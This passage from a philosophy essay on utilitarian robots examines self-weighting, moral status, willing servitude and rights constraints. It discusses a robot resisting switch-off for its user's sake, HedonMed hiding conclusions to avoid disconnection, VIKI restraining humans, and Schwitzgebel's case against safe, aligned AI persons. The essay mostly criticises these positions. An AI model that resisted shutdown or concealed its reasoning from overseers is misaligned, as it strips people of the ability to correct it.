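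Anderson and Anderson, by contrast, sketch a robot for a home for elderly people, EthEl, that has a duty to maintain itself, which competes with its duties to the residents. When its batteries run low and no other duty is pending, it goes back to its charging corner. A robot that gave itself no weight would normally charge at the same moment, because a flat battery would leave the residents without help the next morning. But on the evening before the home scrapped both robots, EthEl would still have a duty to recharge, while the other robot would have no reason to.

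A robot that protects itself because it is useful also has a reason to resist being switched off. If it expects to do 29 points of good over the next fortnight, it will count being switched off as a loss of 29 points to the user, and may calculate that the user is better off if it rolls out of reach. Giving itself no weight doesn't prevent this, since the robot would be resisting for the user's sake. Russell thinks machines should be uncertain about what people want, and this helps, because an uncertain robot can take someone reaching for the switch as evidence that its forecast of future good is wrong. The Utilibot lacks this uncertainty because its utilities are fixed.

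### Moral saints

People find it hard to live as utilitarians because the theory's obligations never stop. In Gips's examples, someone about to eat in a restaurant ought to ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children, and someone on the way to the cinema ought to stay home and send the ticket money to a charity that inoculates newborns. Critics say such a demanding theory doesn't suit humans. Gips replied that few people live flawlessly as "moral saints", but that a robot could. He imagined a government or a wealthy philanthropist building thousands of ethical robots and releasing them into the world to help people.

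He then wondered whether people would like the consequences, and suggested that a robot capable of ethical reasoning might do better as an adviser. His doubts were reasonable. The theory demands no painful sacrifice from a robot, which has no comforts to give up, but the robot's owner bought it to do housework. A robot that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would judge a vaccination more important than a clean kitchen, and might leave to work for the charity or urge its owner to sell it and donate the proceeds. The owner would then bear some of the sacrifice. This may be what morality requires, but few households would pay for such a robot, and a manufacturer would have a strong incentive to make it give the customer's welfare extra weight.

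Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, give an evolutionary reason to expect machines to do better than people. People evolved in competition with one another and may have acquired a survival mechanism that inclines them to act unethically. Machines didn't evolve this way and lack the inclination. *Robot Be Good*, also by Anderson and Anderson, adds that people favour those close to them and get carried away by their emotions, whereas a properly trained machine could be impartial and could take human emotions into account without having any.

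This is a good argument against one source of bias, but it doesn't show that a robot would be unbiased, because somebody has to choose the weights or the examples from which the robot learns them. A care robot that always recommended its maker's brand of bandage would be serving its maker's interests, even if it gave its own no weight. A designer can at least inspect and change a weight in a formula, which nobody can do with a nurse's affection for a favourite patient. This advantage is smaller when the robot's values are spread through a large trained model, because there may be no single number to inspect.

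### The integrity objection

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a deeper objection to utilitarianism than that it is tiring. He described a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian might justify saving the wife, perhaps because the world goes better when husbands and wives look after each other. Williams replied that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope he would save her simply because she was his wife. Requiring an impartial reason separates the man from a motive that most people consider perfectly moral.

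The integrity objection generalizes the example. A person's projects and attachments hold that person's life together, and utilitarianism requires people to set them aside whenever another action would produce more total utility. Williams considered this an attack on a person's integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness. Susan Wolf raised a similar worry about moral saints, people whose every desire gives way to morality. Being such a person seems to her to require "either the lack or the denial of the existence of an identifiable ...".

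Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, considers this a powerful objection to utilitarianism for human beings. He doesn't think that utilitarians can escape it by separating a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. They can tell the man to save his wife without calculating, but their permission still depends on the total, and that dependence is what Williams found troubling. (Grau does recommend a sophisticated reply by another philosopher, Peter Railton.)

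But Grau thinks the objection carries little weight for robots. It applies only to an agent with commitments that can conflict with the general good, and a robot's builder largely decides whether it has any. In Wolf's terms, a robot saint can lack the self that a human saint has to deny.

Grau tests the idea on the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can rescue either a detective, Del Spooner, or a young girl. It gives Spooner a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, and it saves Spooner, who never forgives it. A utilitarian could object that the robot miscalculated, since the girl had more years ahead of her and probably more people who would mourn her. It should have tried to save her if her survival was worth more than about 4.1 times his. But Grau reads Spooner as objecting to the calculation itself, because a human being would have gone to the girl without one. That objection would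 make sense against the girl's father, who would have to set aside his love for her to calculate, but the robot has no such love to set aside.

Grau's reply addresses the harm that utilitarianism does to the agent, but not the harm it may do to other people. Grau himself rejects utilitarian robots for dealings with humans because of what they might do to individuals. Even the example of the wife is partly about how she is affected. If a lonely user has lived with a companion robot for ten years and believes that it cares about her in particular, she may be hurt to learn that it would have left her to help two strangers. Building the robot without a self doesn't remove this problem, though builders can avoid making it worse by not advertising the robot as a friend.

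Grau also says that a robot's nature is to a very large extent, but not entirely, up to its creator, because some robots may develop in ways that nobody predicted. The more a robot learns after it leaves the factory, the less its builders can promise that it has no projects.

### A machine with one duty

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the ethicists Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue that a care machine has only one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare impartially. They reason that human beings have this one duty and that artificial agents have the same duties as human beings. They say this may have to wait for technology that doesn't yet exist.

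The argument doesn't rely on anything special about robots. Someone who thinks people must also keep promises or respect rights, whatever the effect on welfare, will reject the first premise, and Lucas and Comstock say they have no room for a full defence of consequentialism. They argue separately that machines would carry out the duty better than people because machines don't get tired or favour their families.

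To satisfice is to take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon introduced the term in economics in the 1950s. Lucas and Comstock count an option as good enough if it makes some people happier overall and makes nobody less happy. The choice also has to account for the effort of gathering information and calculating. Their imaginary machine, HedonMed, would find all the options that pass, treat any one of them as binding, and act on it.

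They don't argue at length for satisficing over maximizing, but their remarks on the drawbacks of deliberation suggest why they prefer it. Suppose an elderly patient, Edith, is late taking a pill. A reminder now is worth 6 points. HedonMed could find a better moment, worth 8, by studying her habits for another hour, but the delay would subtract 3 points and leave only 5, so it should remind her now. Checking whether an option is good enough also takes less work than proving that no better one exists, especially when there are many options.

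But a sensible maximizer would also remind her now. Waiting is worth 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 6, so a machine that counts the loss from thinking longer will stop without a separate rule about what is good enough. The two methods differ only when the machine already knows about the better option and can take it without further loss. A maximizer must then choose the 8, while a satisficer may choose the 6. Philosophers often defend this freedom for humans by arguing that people shouldn't have to spend every free evening doing the most good they can. A robot with no free time to protect doesn't need this freedom, so the argument for robot saints weakens the case for letting a robot settle for less.

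The test for a good enough option is also stricter than Lucas and Comstock seem to intend. Read literally, it would rule out calling a nurse away from her lunch to save Edith's life, because that makes the nurse slightly less happy. Elsewhere they weigh losses against gains as ordinary utilitarians do. In one example, Paul wants a drug for a small, tolerable pain, but Peter will die without it, and they have the doctor give it to Peter without hesitation. In their last sentence, they give machines "only the duty to produce the greatest good", which is a duty to maximize.

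Lucas and Comstock compare HedonMed with Anderson and Anderson's EthEl, which balances duties to benefit the patient, prevent harm and respect the patient's autonomy. HedonMed treats autonomy as one part of welfare. Because feeling in control is critical to a good life, it would override Edith only on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. As Lucas and Comstock read it, EthEl would never override a fully autonomous refusal.

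When short of time or information, HedonMed would fall back on rules of thumb such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes". The idea comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who reserved utilitarian calculation for ideal conditions. Gary Varner compares these rules to the instrument landing system that guides a pilot who can't see the runway. HedonMed would keep calculating after applying a rule, and would replace the rule's answer if it found a better one.

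At first, HedonMed's advice would match EthEl's, since doctors would stop using a machine whose advice they found outrageous. Later it might depart from accepted opinion and persuade experts to change their minds. But Lucas and Comstock add that if HedonMed expected a decision to seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to disconnect it, it would have a decisive reason not to give that decision. They describe this reason as the machine's own survival. Since its one duty concerns welfare, survival must matter only instrumentally, as in the kitchen fire example, because a disconnected machine helps nobody.

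The consequences here are worse than a robot rolling away from its user. HedonMed would be hiding its conclusions from the people who might need to correct it. Lucas and Comstock want patients to trust the machine because it can give reasons for its decisions, but a patient couldn't tell whether the reasons it gave were the real ones.

### If the robot can be harmed

Gips's formula multiplies the robot's welfare by the weight it gives itself, so the robot contributes nothing to the total if either number is zero. If nothing can make the robot better or worse off, its welfare is always zero and a zero self-weight harms no one. The −60 in the kitchen fire then represents only the cost of repairs. If the robot can suffer, the −60 is a real loss that the zero weight leaves out of the calculation. Gips recognized that somebody has to decide who counts as a person. His list of disputed cases included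 strangers, foreigners, fetuses and whales, and ended with robots.

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, argues that a being matters morally in its own right only if it has interests, and that all and only sentient beings have them. By sentience he means the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. A car needs oil to run, but it has no point of view from which running is better than seizing up, so nobody can change the oil for the car's sake. A plant is alive but has no interests, and a sentient robot would have them even though it wasn't alive.

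DeGrazia thinks consciousness is not enough either, because a robot might think consciously and pursue aims while finding nothing pleasant or unpleasant, and then nothing could be done for its sake. Frances Kamm asked him about angel-like beings that feel nothing but still prefer to act morally, since thwarting them might seem to go against their interests. DeGrazia answers that if they care about their aims, being thwarted will feel bad to them, which makes them sentient, and if they don't care, nothing can hurt them. He allows readers who disagree to add conscious beings with values to the list.

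Sentience doesn't require a body that feels pain. DeGrazia imagines a robot that has no sensations but gets frustrated when it brings a child to school late for the second time in a week. Its frustration would be enough to give it interests. A robot saint that merely computes people's welfare may have no welfare of its own, but one that felt distress whenever it failed to help would have interests because of its altruism. A designer who tried to make a robot care more deeply about people might therefore create a being whose welfare it is wrong to ignore.

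#### Robots among robots

Once robots have welfare, a robot that gives its own welfare no weight is no longer utilitarian. Suppose one of two sentient robots has to enter a hot boiler room, where robot A would lose 10 units of welfare and robot B would lose 6. Each robot ignores its own loss, so each prefers to go itself and spare the other. If A reaches the door first, the total loss is 10 when it could have been 6. If each robot gave its own welfare the same weight as the other's, both would calculate that B should go.

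Grau recommends equal weights for robots that can feel but have no strong sense of themselves as individuals. He compares them with animals, drawing on Robert Nozick's discussion of the view that people may sacrifice an animal, but not a person, when the total benefit exceeds the loss to the one sacrificed. Unlike animals, these robots might be able to weigh the benefit against the loss themselves. Grau concludes that they should treat one another along utilitarian lines and that people should regard them in the same way. On this view, the film's robots would be behaving well when they work as a mass and give up one of their number without fuss.

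Grau qualifies the comparison in a note, where he agrees with Nozick's suspicion that utilitarianism is incomplete even for animals. He also accepts Kamm's point that it seems wrong to inflict great suffering on one animal to give slight relief to many. If it is wrong to do this to a dog, it should be wrong to do it to a robot that feels as much as a dog. Grau's robot ethics therefore needs some limit on adding up small benefits, but he doesn't say what that limit is.

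Grau advises thinking hard before building robots that resemble people more closely. He describes an "existential" self, one that can ask whether its life is meaningful. It might be immoral to give a robot such a self, with projects and commitments, and then make it subordinate them all to an impartial sum of welfare. The integrity objection would apply to that robot just as it applies to people. If a simpler machine can do the work equally well, the builder should leave the self out. Grau worried about Gips's enthusiasm for "magnificent" robots that deserved better than Asimov's laws. Making a machine serve people wrongs nobody as long as the machine lacks the features that would make its service slavery.

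#### Robots that are owed nothing

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, wants builders to settle the question in advance. Despite the title, she means that robots should be servants that people own. Owners should have no obligations to them beyond the ordinary decency people show a piano or a rare car, and builders have an obligation to keep it that way. Builders should mass-produce the bodies, continuously back up each robot's memory to another site, and avoid designing robots to suffer, so that nobody has to hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building.

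Bryson also worries that people will value robots too much. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that didn't work at all, and well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. If a machine has no welfare, any time and money spent for its sake are lost to people. In Gips's terms, the mistake is to assign a positive number to a being whose correct number is zero. The backups she proposes also weaken the instrumental reason for self-protection, since a robot that can resume work in a new body loses little by smothering the fire. Bryson denies that robots bear moral responsibility, but that view is about who answers for their decisions, not whether they can be harmed.

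Bryson's proposal is attractive because a robot built her way would not be harmed by giving its own welfare no weight. However, it depends on builders knowing what produces suffering. She reasons that a robot won't mind frustration unless somebody programs it to, which is convincing for a robot whose goals an engineer writes line by line. But a large trained model acquires much of its behaviour in ways no one specified. DeGrazia warns that the advances that make robots good at their work might also make them sentient, even if no one intended it.

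Builders also have no simple way to check whether a robot is conscious or a person. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes agency, theory of mind (understanding what others think) and self-awareness as conditions for being a person, and finds the evidence on whether present AI systems meet them "surprisingly inconclusive". DeGrazia favours tests that include questioning a robot about ideas such as an afterlife or an out-of-body experience, which should be hard to grasp without being conscious. A system trained on human writing could repeat what people have said about these ideas, so the tester has to restrict its training text, which rules out using the test on most of today's conversational systems.

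A utilitarian could respond to the doubt by multiplying the robot's possible loss by the chance that it is real. If there is a 1% chance that the robot can suffer, its self-weight should be about 0.01. The robot would still smother the kitchen fire, because 0.01 is far below 0.36, but it would no longer accept 60 points of damage to save the user from less than 0.6 points of discomfort. The user would lose almost nothing. This approach is reasonable for a robot that might have feelings like an animal's, but not for one that might be a person, to whom DeGrazia would give rights that a larger total of welfare can't override.

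#### Willing servants

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, accepts that some robots could be persons and still thinks it is permissible to build them to serve. Slaves work against their will, but a robot that found the smell of fresh laundry as rewarding as people find their greatest pleasures would want to do the washing. Similarly, people have bred retrievers to love fetching, and throwing a stick for one does not seem to wrong it.

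The case closest to a utilitarian robot is in Petersen's *Designing People to Serve*. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order, with a button for someone who enjoys nothing more than making others happy. He argues that natural selection could conceivably produce human beings like this in the far future, and that it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of such a person. Petersen sees no reason why the copy's origin should make creating it wrong, or why it should matter if the copy were made of metal instead of flesh.

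He has answers to the usual objections:

- A servant that can reflect on its desires and reject them is as free as a person born with a taste for food, and if it does reject them, nobody may force it to work.
- A life of laundry may be less rich than a sculptor's, but a sculptor robot would have been a different individual, so the laundry robot has lost nothing, and adding a contented life to the world seems permissible.
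- People could learn that some robots like chores without coming to expect the same of everyone.

Petersen's robots are much more demanding to live with than Bryson's. People couldn't own them, would have to respect their wishes, and would have to let them leave. If nudity became fashionable and there was no laundry left to do, people would owe the laundry robots clothes dirtied just so they could wash them. People would have to give such a robot full weight, whatever weight it gave itself. Petersen also thinks it would be wrong to design a person to crave tasks that are dangerous for it. That rules out the altruist in the kitchen fire if the robot is a person, because a robot that gave itself no weight would go into the flames to spare someone a cough.

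The copying argument compares two creatures but leaves out the person who chose the robot's desires. The buyer chose them in order to get free help, which the parents of the naturally kind child didn't do. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), Adam Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. If he is right, the robot's sincere enthusiasm doesn't excuse the designer, because the designer installed it.

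Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, hold that an AI deserving as much moral consideration as a human being should have self-respect. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that AI persons should in general be neither safe nor aligned. Safe here means that an AI can be relied on not to act against human interests, and aligned means that its goals match human goals. He reasons that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first, even when that is worse for others. A robot person that gave itself no weight would be the clearest example of what he thinks designers should not make.

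Builders also have a practical reason to follow Grau and keep household robots well short of personhood, since few families would want one that might fight back. Petersen admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is wrong with his own conclusion. He also points out that people once thought they had good reasons for human slavery, and that anyone able to build willing robots would have a great incentive to justify using them. He therefore wants a wide margin for error if the dispute is unresolved when such robots become possible.

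## Whether a robot may trade one person's welfare for another's

A robot that gives no weight to its own welfare still needs a way to choose between people. In the rescue scene from *I, Robot*, the robot apparently values Del Spooner and the girl equally, and saves Spooner because his chance of survival is 45% and hers is 11%. A calculation of expected welfare would favour the girl only if her survival were worth more than about 4.1 times his.

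The girl's youth alone would probably not justify saving her instead of Spooner. Suppose he has 35 years left and she has 70. Going to him is worth 0.45 × 35 = 15.75 expected years of life, and going to her is worth 0.11 × 70 = 7.7. For the two options to be equal, her survival would have to be worth about 143 years, so other benefits, such as sparing her family's grief, would have to account for the other 73. Grau mentions several considerations in her favor, including that she is probably capable of great joy, while Spooner is a grumpy man with few friends and one elderly grandmother.

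Someone who objects to the rescue might think that the robot calculated welfare incorrectly, that it should not have made the calculation at all, or that such calculations ignore people's rights. If the calculation was wrong, better estimates will fix it, and the robot will still be utilitarian.

Grau reads Spooner as objecting to any calculation at all. He draws on a later scene in which Sonny, another robot, is about to help Spooner save humanity, and Spooner orders him to save Susan Calvin, whom Spooner cares about, instead. Insofar as this is a complaint about attachments, it is the integrity objection, which has little force against a robot without attachments. The rest of the complaint is hard to hold consistently. When Spooner says that "11% is more than enough", he is judging a probability, and he would presumably not say the same of 0.1%. He seems to want children to come first whenever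 they have a reasonable chance of survival, and an engineer could program that rule as easily as the calculation.

The complaint about rights doesn't fit the rescue well, because the robot can't save both people, doesn't injure the girl, and doesn't use her to save Spooner. It fits VIKI, the film's central computer, much better. VIKI interprets Asimov's first law as protecting humanity as a whole, and concludes that it must sacrifice some humans and take away some freedoms. Grau points out that the film gives no reason to doubt VIKI's forecast that people will otherwise destroy themselves, or to think that its robots use more force than they need. If viewers still feel that the robots have done something terrible, it can't be because VIKI miscalculated.

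Some viewers may object to the paternalism of restraining people for their own good. Grau replies that paternalism offends largely because those who practise it often don't have people's best interests in mind, and nothing in the film suggests that this is true of VIKI. But some of the people VIKI's robots restrain come to serious harm, and a safer future for everyone else doesn't obviously make up for that.

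### The separateness of persons

Grau describes a simpler case in which a doctor kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five others. The healthy person is lonely and unhappy, and the five would enjoy and create more happiness than that person could. If each of the five gains 30 years and the healthy person loses 40, the killing adds 150 years of life and takes away 40. Loneliness counts against the victim because an unhappy person has less happiness to lose and nobody would grieve. A utilitarian doctor looking for a donor would therefore start with people who live alone and have no one to protect them.

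Utilitarians often reply that such killings would frighten people away from hospitals and lower total welfare. This is a good practical reason against such a robot surgeon, especially since a journalist could find out how the manufacturer had programmed it. But it makes the patient's safety depend on the risk of discovery, and it would no longer apply if the robot could pass the death off as heart failure.

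John Rawls gave a deeper explanation of what is wrong, known as the separateness of persons objection. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation this year for ten healthy years afterwards, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. According to Rawls, utilitarianism extends this way of choosing from one life to a whole society, as if everyone's experiences belonged to a single person. The donor's death, like the pain of the operation, would then be justified by a larger gain, even though the donor gets none of that gain.

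A robot without projects of its own avoids the integrity objection, but Grau argues that no such redesign answers Rawls's objection, because the wrong is what happens to the victim. Killing a patient for organs wrongs the patient whether the surgeon is a tormented human or a machine with no self.

Changing the weights may not help either. Gips's option of giving extra weight to people who are badly off would strengthen the case for killing the donor, because the five dying patients are worse off than the healthy donor. To protect the donor reliably, the designer would have to stop the robot from trading that life for other people's benefit, and the robot would then no longer be an act utilitarian.

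Grau therefore rejects using utilitarian robots to interact with humans or to give ethical advice to people whose actions affect others. Gips suggested a similar advisory role.

The separateness of persons can't support this conclusion by itself, because it would rule out too much. A lifeguard who saves five drowning people instead of one also lets one person lose so that others gain, and few people would call that unjust. Unlike the doctor, the lifeguard doesn't kill anyone. Grau's argument therefore depends on a right not to be harmed for other people's benefit, and the separateness of persons helps explain why a benefit to others doesn't cancel the harm. He appeals to most people's existing belief in this right, which won't persuade a committed utilitarian.

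### If robots are not moral agents

In a chapter of the 2017 collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves agree that a doctor must not kill for organs but deny that the same prohibition applies to a robot. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, they argue that robots aren't really moral agents, so an ethics for robots should be consequentialist.

A falling branch can't breach a duty, because it can't understand one or act on it. If it must fall on either one person or five, everyone has reason to hope that it falls on the one. If a robot is like the branch in this respect, it can't breach a duty either, and we can compare only how good or bad the results of its behaviour would be. This argument is the strongest challenge to Grau, because it is compatible with everything he says about what human beings owe one another.

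But Talbot, Jenkins and Purves add that humans, who are moral agents, may still be wrong to build such robots. A hospital that ordered a robot to harvest organs might do something very wrong, even though the robot would not. In practice this restores much of what Grau wanted, since a manufacturer can't excuse its decision to build the robot by pointing out that the robot has no duties.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves allow exceptions when a conflict between respecting rights and maximizing utility is unlikely to arise. Francis and Karhu (2023) report their reasoning in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*. It may be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to give someone a 0.01% chance of death in return for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches, if the objection to a risk of harm falls faster than the risk itself. A programmer could then let a machine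 kill one person to cure a billion headaches, provided there was only a 0.01% chance that the machine would ever face the choice. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves apply this to autonomous vehicles, which will rarely have to choose between rights and utility.

Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if reasons against harming people worked so differently from reasons to benefit them. They also point out that the exception shrinks once a company sells many machines. If each of 100,000 vehicles has a 0.01% chance of a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of them will have one is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%, and the company should expect about ten. The exception might therefore cover a single laboratory prototype such as Utilibot 1.0, but not a successful household product.

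The main argument also leaves unclear how robots could have a duty to produce the best results if they can't have duties because they aren't agents. Francis and Karhu agree that today's autonomous systems are not moral agents, and for that reason consider talk of what the systems "ought" to do misleading at best. A toaster ought to toast bread in the sense that one that doesn't is defective. This use of the word doesn't favour consequentialism, since in the same sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire on a properly authorized order, even at an innocent civilian.

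In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2024) argues that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when there is smoke, and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey, although neither is an agent. This may help Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, because there could then also be reasons for a robot to produce good results. But they would need to explain why another person's right couldn't be one of those reasons.

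Philosophers disagree about whether robots can be agents. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that human moral decisions require, such as empathy. A related claim is that robots only follow pre-programmed rules and can't appreciate reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this claim outdated and cites AlphaGo, a program that used machine learning to beat the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo is weak evidence that robots can appreciate reasons, because a program can find moves nobody taught it without recognizing a person's right as a reason to stop.

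Semler makes a better case in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*. She argues that moral agency depends on four capacities, none of which requires consciousness: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. The Utilibot would act but have no concept of a right, so Talbot, Jenkins and Purves could still exempt it from duties, but not a later robot that had all four capacities. By their argument, the case for making a robot consequentialist would weaken as designers gave it more moral understanding.

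### Who the constraint belongs to

Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, considers the same problem from the victim's side. On the usual view, a person's right not to be harmed corresponds to other people's duty not to harm them. If a self-driving car has no duties, it is unclear how the rights of someone it kills have been violated. Usually a designer or operator has breached a duty to the victim, but Eggert also considers machines so independent that no human's breach of duty explains the harm.

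Eggert thinks people harmed by such machines presumably have their rights violated, which normally gives them a claim to compensation, so she rejects the idea that they have simply had bad luck, like someone struck by lightning. She also doubts that anything can violate a right without being a moral agent. A designer could make the machine behave as though it had duties, but it would still not understand why they mattered or want to get the decision right. Eggert thinks people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents with that understanding and desire.

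One of Eggert's examples is the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Many people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. If pushing is wrong partly because the pusher deliberately uses someone as a tool, that part of the wrong might not apply to a robot, which may have no intentions in the relevant sense. People could then turn a forbidden killing into a permissible one by having a machine do it. Eggert raises this as a worry, not as a conclusion she accepts. She suggests that designers may be able to avoid it with rules based on the rights of potential victims, such as a rule that a weapon must never kill civilians.

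The disagreement between Grau and Talbot, Jenkins and Purves therefore turns on what the constraint against harming one person for others is based on.

| Basis of the constraint | What it implies for a robot that pushes | What it implies for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| The duty of whoever acts | No breach, if the robot is not an agent | Depends on whether programming a push counts as pushing |
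| The right of the person harmed | The victim suffers what nobody may do to them | Must not arrange it |
| The designer's choice | Nothing to justify or condemn in the push itself | Must justify the program to the people it may harm |

Philosophy, et cetera's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* gives a reason to doubt that the constraint concerns only the person who acts. In its example, a bystander at the footbridge holds that view and shouts "Push!" to someone else. The bystander can consistently want the push, since it saves five people and someone else does it. If the shouting seems wrong, the constraint must also give other people a reason to oppose the push. A designer who hopes that a robot will push is in a worse position than the bystander, because the designer also causes the push.

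Basing the constraint on the victim also has a difficulty. If violations of rights are bad, a robot should apparently kill one person to prevent five murders, which again breaches the constraint. A common reply is that each agent must keep to the constraint even when breaking it would mean fewer violations overall. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a duty-following AI agent that combines the two ideas. The constitution treats persons as inviolable, but it also forbids the agent to break a constraint to prevent greater violations by others and tells it to keep its own moral agency untainted.

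A clean record matters little to a robot with no conscience, and even less to the person it harms. The victim's right is a better basis for the rule against killing one person to save others. The donor has a right not to be killed for anyone's benefit, even to save people whom someone else is about to murder. On this view, the right is not part of a total that the robot should maximize, and it applies whether or not the robot is an agent.

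*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) also recommends starting with the person who could suffer and setting strict boundaries for the AI around that person. The theory describes how people make moral judgements. They see AI systems as able to act but not to suffer, and since they can't punish or forgive a machine, they look for a developer, company or government to hold accountable. A description of people's judgements can't prove who has the duty, but it suggests that a bereaved family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot had none.

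An engineer can combine constraints with the pursuit of good results without settling the moral theory. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes several designs for agents that may come across extra victims during an assigned task. One design rescues them whenever this improves overall utility, even if that breaks a prohibition, such as one against entering a hazardous area. Another also looks for extra people to save, but only in ways the prohibitions allow. A rule about hazardous areas would not protect the donor in Grau's case, so a designer would have to include a prohibition against sacrificing one person for others.

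### Deciding before anyone knows who will lose

Francis and Karhu focus on the programmer, who often has to decide long before anyone knows whom the machine will harm. They imagine three unconscious patients with blood types A, B and AB. All three have a disease that will develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug would save the two who would have died but kill the one who would have survived.

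Before the form is known, each patient has a two-thirds chance of dying without the drug and a one-third chance with it. Once the form is known, giving the drug means killing a particular healthy patient to save two others, which most people would hesitate to do. Francis and Karhu argue that a programmer may irrevocably set a medical robot to give the drug before the form is known, although it would be wrong for a doctor to give it later, knowing who would die.

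To support this, they imagine a separate drug for each patient. Giving one patient the drug halves that patient's risk of death and affects nobody else, so it seems permissible. The same is true for the other two. Giving all three patients their drugs has exactly the same effect as the original treatment.

This is a partial answer to Rawls. Each patient accepts a smaller risk to escape a larger one, so the trade is between risks to the same person. The organ case can have the same structure. Suppose five of six people will suffer organ failure and nobody knows which five. If a robot will kill the sixth and give the organs to the others, everyone's chance of death falls from five-sixths to one-sixth. Francis and Karhu acknowledge that most people would find such a machine abhorrent. They claim only that a program in everyone's interest beforehand has some justification, though perhaps not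 enough.

The argument also depends on people having similar chances of gaining and losing. Grau's doctor chooses a victim who is lonely and unhappy. If a robot made the same calculation, people who lived alone could predict that they would be donors more often than beneficiaries, so they would have good reason to reject the program from the start.

Johann Frick objects that a procedure must be justifiable to each person at every stage, including a stage that a machine carries out. He imagines a machine that selects ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Even if a 90% chance of a cure made the lottery a good bet for every child, starting the machine seems wrong. Frick argues that this is because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once the lottery had selected them.

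Francis and Karhu reply that only human acts need justifying. Someone must justify programming and starting the machine, but its later behaviour can be neither justified nor unjustified. They test Frick's explanation with an imaginary button that immediately kills ten children at random. Doctors then experiment on the bodies, which the children had agreed to let them do after death. No one picks out a particular child and then kills that child, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong as starting Frick's machine. They conclude that killing children to use their bodies is especially wrong.

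This answers Frick but gives some support to Grau. If killing people for their bodies is wrong even when a lottery chooses the victims and a machine kills them, the wrong depends on how the program treats the people it kills, not on who acts or what anyone knows about the victims' identities. Giving people a fair chance beforehand may not remove that wrong.

An off switch raises another problem for the argument. It could be right to program the medical robot to give the drug, and then right to stop it once someone knows which patient is threatened. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can stop later. Alternatively, it might be permissible to let the machine continue because everyone was given a fair chance, just as people may stand by the result of a fair lottery. Household robots need off switches, so only the second suggestion could help their designers.

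### One user and two

Utilibot 1.0 largely avoids the separateness-of-persons objection because it counts only one person's welfare. When it weighs an unpleasant taste against a lower risk of a second heart attack, the same user bears the loss and receives the gain, and Rawls's argument allows this kind of trade. The user may still complain of paternalism if the robot makes the trade without asking.

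However, the robot gives no weight to the welfare of anyone else in the room. Suppose the user has an asthma attack and a visitor with asthma has an inhaler in her bag. The robot would take the inhaler even if the visitor had started wheezing too, because it doesn't count her loss. A utilitarian that counted everyone would at least compare the two risks. A single-user robot can therefore treat outsiders worse than the utilitarian that Grau rejects would, and it needs either to count their welfare or to follow a rule against taking from them.

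Utilibot 3.0 would have two people to consider, and Cloos says nothing about their rights. Suppose a couple, Ruth and Leo, both struggle to breathe and the robot has one oxygen tank. With oxygen, Ruth has a 45% chance of survival and Leo has an 11% chance. Neither will survive without it. This is the same choice as the film's rescue, and giving Ruth the tank violates nobody's rights. Now suppose Leo is already wearing the mask when Ruth collapses. The probabilities and the calculation are the same, but the robot would have to pull the mask off a man who needs it. A robot that only maximizes welfare can't treat that as a reason against the act unless it affects welfare in some other way.

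Less dramatic conflicts would be more common. If vacuuming at seven each morning is worth 3 points to Ruth and takes 2 from Leo, who works nights, the robot will vacuum every day. Over a year Ruth gains 1,095 points and Leo loses 730. The robot doesn't violate Leo's rights in the way the doctor violates the donor's, but Rawls's point still applies, because Ruth's clean floors don't compensate Leo for his lost sleep. The sum also assumes that the robot can compare Ruth's points with Leo's, which is a separate problem. Couples often settle such conflicts by taking turns or trading favours, but a robot that records only the total wouldn't take into account that the same person loses every time.

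Ruth and Leo could agree on a rule for the oxygen when they buy the robot. If each is equally likely to be the one with the better chance, giving the tank to whoever is likelier to survive gives each of them a 22.5% chance of surviving such an emergency, compared with 14% for a coin toss. Both have reason to choose the first rule, and Francis and Karhu's argument would support programming it. But Cloos's robot begins by asking about medical history. If the questionnaire shows that Leo has bad lungs and will nearly always be the one with the 11% chance, the rule leaves him with almost no chance of survival, while a coin toss would give him 5.5%. Leo, unlike Ruth, then has a reason to refuse the rule.

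## Fixed safety limits and moral rules instead of case-by-case calculation

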